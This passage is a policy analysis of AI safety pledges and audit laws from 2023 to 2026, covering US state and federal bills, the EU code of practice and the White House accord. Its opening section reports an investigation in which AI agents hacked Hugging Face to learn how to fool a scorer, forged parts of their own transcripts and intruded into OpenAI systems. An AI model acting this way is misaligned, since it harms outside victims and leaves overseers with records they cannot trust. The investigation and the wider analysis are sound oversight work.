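OpenAI invited METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

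Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken in to get test solutions, but the investigators found that the agents already had a way to generate the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know this, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' motive.

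No outsider could have learned this from Hugging Face's systems alone. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

They also had to check whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They started with only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Too few matched, and their second draft warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set.

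With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed they had identified who wrote six more. They learned only then that some agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own transcripts. The fakes affected about 7% of the transcripts, and those the investigators found were small experiments. A report based on the first set would have left out the faking.

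OpenAI controlled much of what the investigation could cover and publish:

- The agreed period ended on 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of its internal investigation or its plans to fix the problems.
- They couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.
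- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. They also acknowledge that there was too much material for people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis, often unreliably.

METR's investigators also knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who had a financial reason to please the firms they audited, METR's investigators were unpaid, but they still depended on companies for future access. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*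 on the LessWrong forum criticised the "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that legislators consider compulsory investigations of serious incidents.

### Failures that nobody outside the firm can observe

The July incidents had victims outside the companies, but only Hugging Face is known to have noticed on its own. Developers could break many of the promises in their frontier AI frameworks without affecting any outsider, at least at first. A developer might skip a test for dangerous abilities, or run it badly, and release a model that causes no visible harm for years.

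The firm in the earlier example promised to spend $3 million a year on safety. If breaking the promise has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that exposes it, the firm keeps the promise only if exposure would cost at least $150 million. A large AI company might well lose that much, so exposure could still deter it. But the firm has to believe that investigators would connect the accident to the missing spending. The public also finds out only after the damage, whereas an audit could find the missing spending before anyone was hurt.

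An incident also doesn't establish whether a firm broke a promise, because whether a breach occurs depends on luck as well as care. Deciding whether OpenAI had followed its own framework would have required examining its safeguards and decisions, which METR's terms excluded. OpenAI said it would take its review to its own Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about whether the company had kept its promises.

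### What staff and incident reports can reveal

Defenders of exposure can reply that "outside the firm" is too strict a test, because employees see what outsiders can't. Staff at OpenAI knew about the 27 June alert that day. If 20 employees know about a broken promise and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 33%. In the earlier example, where exposure brought a $10 million penalty, a 33% chance of exposure would be enough to make the firm keep its promise.

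If only five employees know, the chance falls to 10%. If legal protection raised each employee's chance of speaking to 5%, the overall chance would rise to 23%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, which is unlikely if they all fear the same employer or hold shares in it. A firm can also limit how many people know. An employee's claim may be mistaken or incomplete, so someone with access to the firm's records still has to check it.

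Compulsory incident reporting doesn't rely on an employee's courage. It could also cover near misses, such as the activity behind the June alert, while there is still time to prevent something worse. But a firm can report only what it has noticed. Under a duty to report breaches promptly after discovery, Anthropic would have had nothing to report until 24 July, although the earliest breaches dated from April. Strict reporting rules might even discourage a firm from searching its own records.

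An auditor can reduce that temptation by checking how the firm looks for incidents as well as which ones it reports. For example, she could search a random sample of test transcripts for signs of a breach and compare what she finds with the firm's incident log. She would need the kind of access that OpenAI gave METR, and she would need it before a victim came forward.

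## AI companies' pledges and audit laws from 2023 to 2026

By the time of the July 2026 incidents, AI companies had been making public promises about safety for three years. Over the same period, legislators in California, New York and Washington wrote third-party audit requirements into several bills and removed them from some. If pledges hold off audit laws, as the theory of pre-emption by self-regulation predicts, the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time should show some sign of it.

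### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have both staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. None of the eight commitments required an audit, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

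The Biden administration presented the pledges as a first step towards rules. Its September 2023 fact sheet, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, described the government as moving "urgently on regulatory action" while working with companies in the meantime. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order didn't require audits, but it was mandatory, so the pledges had not prevented all regulation. President Trump later rescinded the order and left the voluntary commitments in place.

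The commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, but they set no deadline for that regulation. They can therefore last indefinitely, and legislators who want to delay can always cite them as a reason to wait.

### Whether companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check of the pledges. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, taken word for word from the White House text. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each criterion these documents showed it met. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and criterion, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

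The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple the lowest, with four (13%). Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but many got those points only because they made no such products. The eight companies that made them averaged 84%.

Companies scored an average of 34% on the third-party reporting commitment, and eight scored zero. The commitment was to offer bounties, so the scores don't measure how many companies had audits.

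The average for securing model weights is less clear, because the study reports it as 23% in its results and 17% in its summary. Only 17% fits the scores for individual companies. Eleven companies scored zero on all three criteria for this commitment and the other five met at most two, so the average can't have been above 21%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft in detail. The scores also don't show what the pledges changed. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

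The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. This may be because the more careful firms volunteered first, but the first group also included most of the largest developers, and some commitments made little sense for the later signatories. For example, securing model weights matters less to a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

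For nearly half of the 480 combinations, an outsider relying on the companies' own documents couldn't confirm that a company had kept its commitment. An auditor with access to internal records could have settled many of these cases, but some commitments, such as "advancing privacy", were too vague to check. The researchers recommended that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

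### The Seoul commitments and California's SB 1047

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more precise commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders would be involved in assessing risks and in checking that the company followed its framework. The frameworks would give auditors a standard to check companies against, but the companies didn't promise auditors the access they would need to do so.

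At the same time, the California legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and, from 2026, hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, three months after the Seoul pledges, so the pledges had not persuaded a majority that the audits were unnecessary.

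Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security. His stated reasons did not rest on the companies' pledges. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, did use the pledges to argue for it, saying it would require large developers to do what they had already committed to do.

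### Audit clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. A July version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the audit clause before passing the bill in September, and Newsom signed it. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly third-party audit, but the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 did not. Both laws kept the duty to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents.

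Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but so does SB 53, so his objection can't explain why California dropped the audit clauses. No reason appears in the bill texts. Companies may have lobbied against the cost, or legislators may have doubted that there were enough competent auditors. The clauses' 2030 start date suggests that Wiener expected the auditing profession to need several years to develop.

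By then most of the largest developers had published frameworks, as they had promised in Seoul, so the deletions are consistent with pledges weakening the case for audits. But legislators kept the duty to publish a framework, which companies had already accepted voluntarily, and dropped the audit duty, which companies had not accepted. If legislators had thought the pledges made laws redundant, they would more likely have dropped the framework duty. The pledges seem instead to have set the level of regulation that legislators could get companies to accept. This would still be a kind of pre-emption, because it weakens the law, but it doesn't depend on persuading legislators that no law is needed.

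### Anthropic's pause pledge

A framework is a less useful standard for auditors if the company can rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development of more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and the world might end up less safe.

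Mattel's commitment to its supplier code had weakened for a similar reason. The argument may be correct, but almost any company could use it to abandon an expensive promise. A rule that bound every developer would remove that justification, at least in the countries that adopted it.

An audit of Anthropic's compliance with its own policy would not have prevented the company from dropping its promise to pause. An auditor would have checked whether Anthropic was ready to pause before the change, but would have had no such promise to check afterward. Legislators who want companies audited against their own frameworks therefore need to set minimum contents for those frameworks, or at least make them harder to weaken.

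### Audit duties return in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law with a much stronger audit clause than the ones California and New York had dropped. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months to check compliance with their own safety plans. Auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and a developer that broke the law could have been fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

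The sponsors then split up the draft, and on 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which has two kinds of outside check. The first applies to any frontier developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Such a developer must publish a framework, comply with it and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.

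The second check applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass the first check but fail the second.

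The bill also addresses companies rewriting their promises. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause pledge if the minimum requirements allowed it, but it would have had to justify the decision publicly.

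Verification organisations would lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the problem and the developer had not acted on their advice. This would give them a reason to report bad news, as repeat measurements did for auditors in Gujarat, but a verifier might approve poor safeguards for years before anything went wrong. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, welcomed the competition between licensed verifiers but wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

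### Attempts to override state laws

The June draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not from regulating how people use AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as the third attempt in Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach a ban to a defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome.

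Unlike these earlier attempts, the June draft offered a federal law with audits in exchange for overriding frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's view that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Both the override and the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Had the audit requirement alone expired, the state laws would have remained overridden with no federal audits in their place.

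An override of state laws can make companies more willing to accept audits. A developer facing several different state laws might save more from a single set of rules than the audits would cost. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo observed that outside auditing had won support from large AI developers as well as safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and these savings may partly explain the developers' support. The basic model of background threats assumes that companies want to avoid the law, but some may have preferred this law to the alternatives.

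### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a developer instead of visiting for a fixed period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice problems that periodic visits miss, but a company that invites them voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

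Two weeks later the promise of outside evaluation spread to more of the industry. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. National Law Review describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
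- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent, what the auditor must test, or how. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Of the components of audit intensity, the accord covers the existence of an audit and part of its scope, but leaves frequency, access, independence and most of the consequences to the company.

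The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), each agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance. Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

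The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, for example by whether it has an auditor on 1 January. But none of them is for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on time, give it a narrow task and meet every deadline without learning whether its safeguards work.

### The case for and against the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American developer had accepted several layers of audit and review. Their joint participation eases the problem Anthropic cited in February, since a company that pays for audits is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors pay too. Chinese developers, however, did not sign. The accord also changed the administration's position. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience"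 (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

A more general argument for the accord's approach, suggested by National Law Review, is that requiring effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which could soon be obsolete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londono (2026) considers the accord positive in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open. The first audits could also serve as the voluntary trials that Brundage and colleagues wanted.

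Critics mostly object to what the accord leaves out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality, and that an auditor might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the Gujarat experiment independently supports the concern about conflicts of interest. National Law Review adds that, without a duty to publish, the public may have to rely on a company's own claim that it passed.

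Another objection is that the meetings at which the companies plan to set common safety standards may raise competition concerns, as the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A law that set the standards would reduce this risk, since companies would not have to agree on them among themselves.

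The critics' larger worry is that the accord will replace a better law. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. Whether that would leave the public worse off depends on how good the voluntary audits are. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit law has a 40% chance of passing and that the accord cuts this to 20%. If a full legal audit counts as 1 and no audit as 0, the expected amount of auditing without the accord is 0.4. If the accord's audits are half as good as legal ones, the expected amount rises to 0.6 (a 20% chance of a full audit and an 80% chance of half of one). If they are only a tenth as good, it falls to 0.28. The accord makes no difference to the expected amount if its audits are a quarter as good. Supporters and critics could therefore agree that the accord makes a law less likely and still disagree about whether the accord is worth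 having, and the public can't easily tell who is right if it never sees the audits.

### Did pledges delay audit laws, shape them or make no difference?

These events only partly support the view that pledges delayed audit laws. California and New York both dropped audit clauses after the major developers had promised to publish frameworks, and in September 2026 the White House offered an accord instead of legislation. This view also fits the experiments in which modest voluntary programmes reduced support for much stricter rules. But California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite two rounds of pledges, and Newsom vetoed it for other reasons. Audit clauses returned to Congress in June 2026, when companies had made more promises than ever. Anthropic's decision in February may have helped revive the clauses by showing how easily a company could withdraw a promise, though the sponsors publicly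 gave other reasons, such as avoiding a patchwork of state rules.

There is better evidence that pledges supplied a template for the laws. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the FRONTIER Act would make them compulsory and have auditors check companies against them. The audit duty, however, did not come from a pledge. Legislators proposed yearly audits in SB 1047 two years before the six companies promised external auditors in the accord. The FRONTIER Act also came before the accord, so any borrowing probably went from the bill to the pledge. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

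A third reading, that incidents drove the audit laws, can't explain where the audit clause came from. The June draft already provided for licensed auditors seven weeks before 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches had happened by the time of that draft, but nobody had discovered them. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's admission, and Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) discusses the two events together. If anything, the compliance audit became less frequent afterwards, changing from every six months to every year, although the bill added a separate assessment for the largest developers.

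Incidents seem to have influenced the accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord's clause on models that hack into systems to disclosures by three of the six signatories. Eastland also mentions public anxiety after the hacks, the approaching November elections and a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. On this evidence, the incidents first led to another pledge, which may have been an attempt to avoid a law that the same incidents had made more likely.

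The public record mostly lacks the evidence needed to separate the three readings. The pledges covered nearly every leading developer at once, so there is no similar industry without pledges for comparison. The most useful records would be the lobbying letters and drafting notes from the weeks in 2025 when legislators removed the audit clauses. If companies argued that their frameworks made audits unnecessary, and legislators repeated the argument, that would support the delay reading. If the discussion was about cost or a shortage of auditors, the pledges probably mattered less. Researchers could also tell a randomly chosen group of legislators about the accord, then ask both that group and other legislators how strongly they support an audit law.

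The FRONTIER Act is a more direct test. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a vote in December. If members who had supported the bill withdrew and cited the accord, that would be evidence that the accord had delayed legislation. If they wrote the accord's board committees and external auditors into the bill, the pledge would have served as a template. If support rose after each new incident, whatever the companies had promised, that would favour the third interpretation. The bill's failure alone wouldn't distinguish between these interpretations, because most bills in Congress fail.

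## Laws that tie audits to voluntary commitments

By the end of September 2026, the European Union, Illinois and California all had laws linking AI developers' promises to outside checks. U.S. federal consumer law, which long predates frontier models, also applies to those promises.

| What the law does with a commitment | Example | Who checks the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervises developers more lightly if they make it | The EU's code of practice | The European Commission |
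| Makes it part of the standard for a compulsory audit | Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires |
| Leaves the audit optional but gives it weight in court | California's SB 813 | An auditor, if the developer hires one |
| Punishes the developer for breaking it, without an audit | California's SB 53 and federal deception law | State and federal enforcers |

These laws are relevant to different versions of the question of whether commitments replace or reinforce audits. For example, the EU code mainly affects how much the regulator checks a developer, while the Illinois law mainly affects how much a promise is worth once someone checks it.

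### Lighter supervision under the EU code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. All must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties broadly. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes one way to meet them. Developers can choose whether to sign it.

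Under Article 53 of the Act, a developer may rely on the code to show that it complies. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Other developers may face more requests for information and access to their models, because the Commission's AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Commission suggests that these developers compare their own measures with the code's. It can also consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

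The regulator therefore checks signatories less, so commitments partly replace supervision. This relief is weaker than the exemptions in Mexico and at OSHA, because signatories keep all their legal duties. The Commission can still demand their documents and evaluate their models, using independent experts if it chooses. Signatories also face the same maximum fine as other developers, which is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

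A signatory describes its measures in a format the AI Office already knows, so the office may learn as much from fewer questions. The Commission's reason for the relief therefore holds even if signatories are no more careful than non-signatories. Suppose the office needs ten exchanges to understand how a non-signatory manages a risk but only four for a signatory. Stopping at four saves work without reducing what the office knows. If it stopped at two, it would understand less about how the signatory manages the risk and would be relying on the signature instead.

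A regulator would have little reason to treat a signature on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as evidence of careful testing. Meta refused to sign in 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither decision shows how carefully the company tests its models.

The code also asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. A signatory may therefore get fewer questions from the Commission but more outside testing. However, the evaluators test only the models and don't audit the company.

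The Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement history to show whether it treats signatories differently. Legislators elsewhere have considered giving credit for the same commitments. Under a draft before the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would have met one of the draft's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

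### Standards in place of an outside assessment

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of some high-risk AI systems may assess their own systems before sale, instead of using an outside assessor, if they have fully applied harmonised standards. The main example is biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces or infers their emotions. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can issue its own specifications where standards are missing. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of them, an outside assessor called a notified body must examine the provider's quality management and technical documents.

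Here too, a voluntary step replaces an outside check, since nobody has to use the standards. Outsiders write harmonised standards, so a provider can't weaken them to make compliance easier, as it could with its own framework. But no outsider has to confirm, before the system goes on sale, that the provider applied the standard. A provider that has misunderstood the standard will skip the assessment that might have revealed the mistake. Mexico's Clean Industry programme avoided this problem by requiring an audit before granting the exemption.

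The exemption also has a limited effect because the Act requires only self-assessment for most other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Some physical products that contain AI, such as medical devices, fall under the assessment rules for that kind of product.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Omnibus. According to National Law Review, the law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to biometric systems, so their providers don't yet have to choose between assessing themselves and hiring a notified body.

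### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in most other respects.

The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier developers with less revenue must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but they don't need an audit.

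The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

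From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the Act. A developer that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to meet this requirement. The Act requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the auditor has to check each developer against its own commitments. The auditor also has to check duties that the developer didn't choose, such as reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours and normally sending the state a quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

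The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power to do their job. Assessing these controls could reveal a weakness before the developer breaks a specific commitment.

Auditors get access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. These limits could make some checks hard, such as tracing sampled messages to their transcripts, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

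Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law also exempts some related information from public records requests. The public will therefore see more than under the White House accord, which requires no publication, but the developer initially decides what to leave out.

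The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The firm in the earlier example, which spends $3 million a year to keep its safety promise, would save money by breaking it and paying the maximum first-violation penalty every year, even if auditors always caught it. If the published findings also cost the firm $10 million in lost business, a discovered violation would cost it $11 million, and it would keep the promise if the chance of discovery were at least about 27%. The audit mainly raises the chance of discovery, so most of the punishment may have to come from the business lost when the findings are published.

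Under SB 315, commitments and audits make each other more valuable. The developer's framework gives the auditor something specific to check, and being audited gives the developer a reason to follow it. The law doesn't let the state reduce a developer's audits because the developer has made more commitments.

### Does auditing a developer against its own framework reward weak promises?

An auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its commitments may pass one that promised very little and criticise another that promised a lot and fell slightly short. Whether developers respond by promising less depends partly on whether readers can tell a strong framework from a weak one.

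Suppose, with invented figures, that a framework's strength *s* runs from 0 to 1 and that following it costs the developer 5*s*² million dollars a year. If customers and staff can judge frameworks, publishing one earns the developer goodwill worth 6*s* million dollars. Without an audit, the developer publishes a framework of strength 1, gains $6 million in goodwill and doesn't follow the framework. If an audit makes the developer follow what it publishes, it chooses a weaker framework, with the strength of 0.6 that maximizes 6*s* − 5*s*².

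Now suppose that outsiders can't tell a strong framework from a weak one, so any developer that passes its audit gains goodwill worth $4 million. A stronger framework then costs more and brings no extra goodwill, so the developer publishes the weakest one it can.

| Situation | Strength of the promise | Strength of what the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1 | 0 |
| Audit, and outsiders can judge frameworks | 0.6 | 0.6 |
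| Audit, and outsiders reward any pass | 0 | 0 |
| Audit, outsiders reward any pass, and the law sets a minimum of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, following the framework costs the developer $1.25 million, which still leaves it $2.75 million better off than with no framework. The legal minimum would not affect the developer in the second row, which already does more than it requires. So a legal minimum is most useful where outsiders are least able to interpret frameworks. Most customers of AI companies probably struggle with this, although large business customers and specialist researchers may do better.

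Even a developer that means to keep its promises has a reason to make them vague. If it makes ten precise promises, and each has an independent 10% chance of being broken in a given year despite real effort, it has a 65% chance of breaking at least one. SB 315 reduces this risk by requiring only substantial compliance and by having the auditor explain each material deviation. But that standard could also let a lenient auditor excuse serious failures.

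SB 315 specifies what a framework must contain, but mostly as a list of subjects. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reviews safeguards before releasing a model, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. A developer could cover every subject while committing to almost nothing. The table gives invented examples of such wording and the minimum content that would close each gap.

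| Wording that would be easy to pass | Minimum content that would close the gap |
|---|---|
| "We test models for dangerous abilities at appropriate intervals" | Named tests before each release and before wide use inside the company |
| "We add safeguards when risk becomes unacceptable" | A threshold that two testers would apply in the same way, and the safeguards that follow when a model crosses it |
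| "We consult outside experts where suitable" | What the experts assess, what they may see and who receives their findings |
| "We may revise this policy as circumstances change" | A notice period before any weakening, with the auditor checking each decision against the version in force at the time |

Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 315 requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their commitments within 30 days, but it doesn't stop them from weakening those commitments.

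Even a precisely worded commitment is inadequate if the developer can set a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. The EU code partly addresses this by asking signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached, and to justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's assessment of the largest developers would cover the adequacy of the framework itself, along with governance and risk monitoring, according to *The Frontier Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

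In a related proposal, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of merely confirming that a company applied the methods it chose. They warn that auditing could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise. Under their approach, weak promises would matter less, but the result would depend more on the auditor's judgement. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a developer ran a test it had promised to run, but they may disagree on whether the test was good enough. A law can reasonably start by having auditors check whether developers ran the tests they promised, provided nobody presents a pass as evidence that the model is safe.

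### Optional audits that count in court

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency designates auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a court consider a developer's audit to a recognised standard when someone sues over harm from its model. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

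An early draft of the bill would have given developers much more legal protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified by an approved body when the harm occurred. The person suing could have rebutted this presumption, but would have needed evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

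As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of facing a lawsuit for $300 million and, without an audit, would lose half the time. Its expected annual loss is $15 million. A $5 million audit that lowers the chance of losing to 40% under the final law would reduce that loss to $12 million. Under the draft, the same audit would lower the chance to 10% and the expected loss to $3 million.

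| | No audit | Audit under the final law | Audit under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from lawsuits | $15 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| Saving from the audit, before its cost | – | $3 million | $12 million |
| Value to the developer of halving the chance of harm | $7.5 million | $6 million | $1.5 million |

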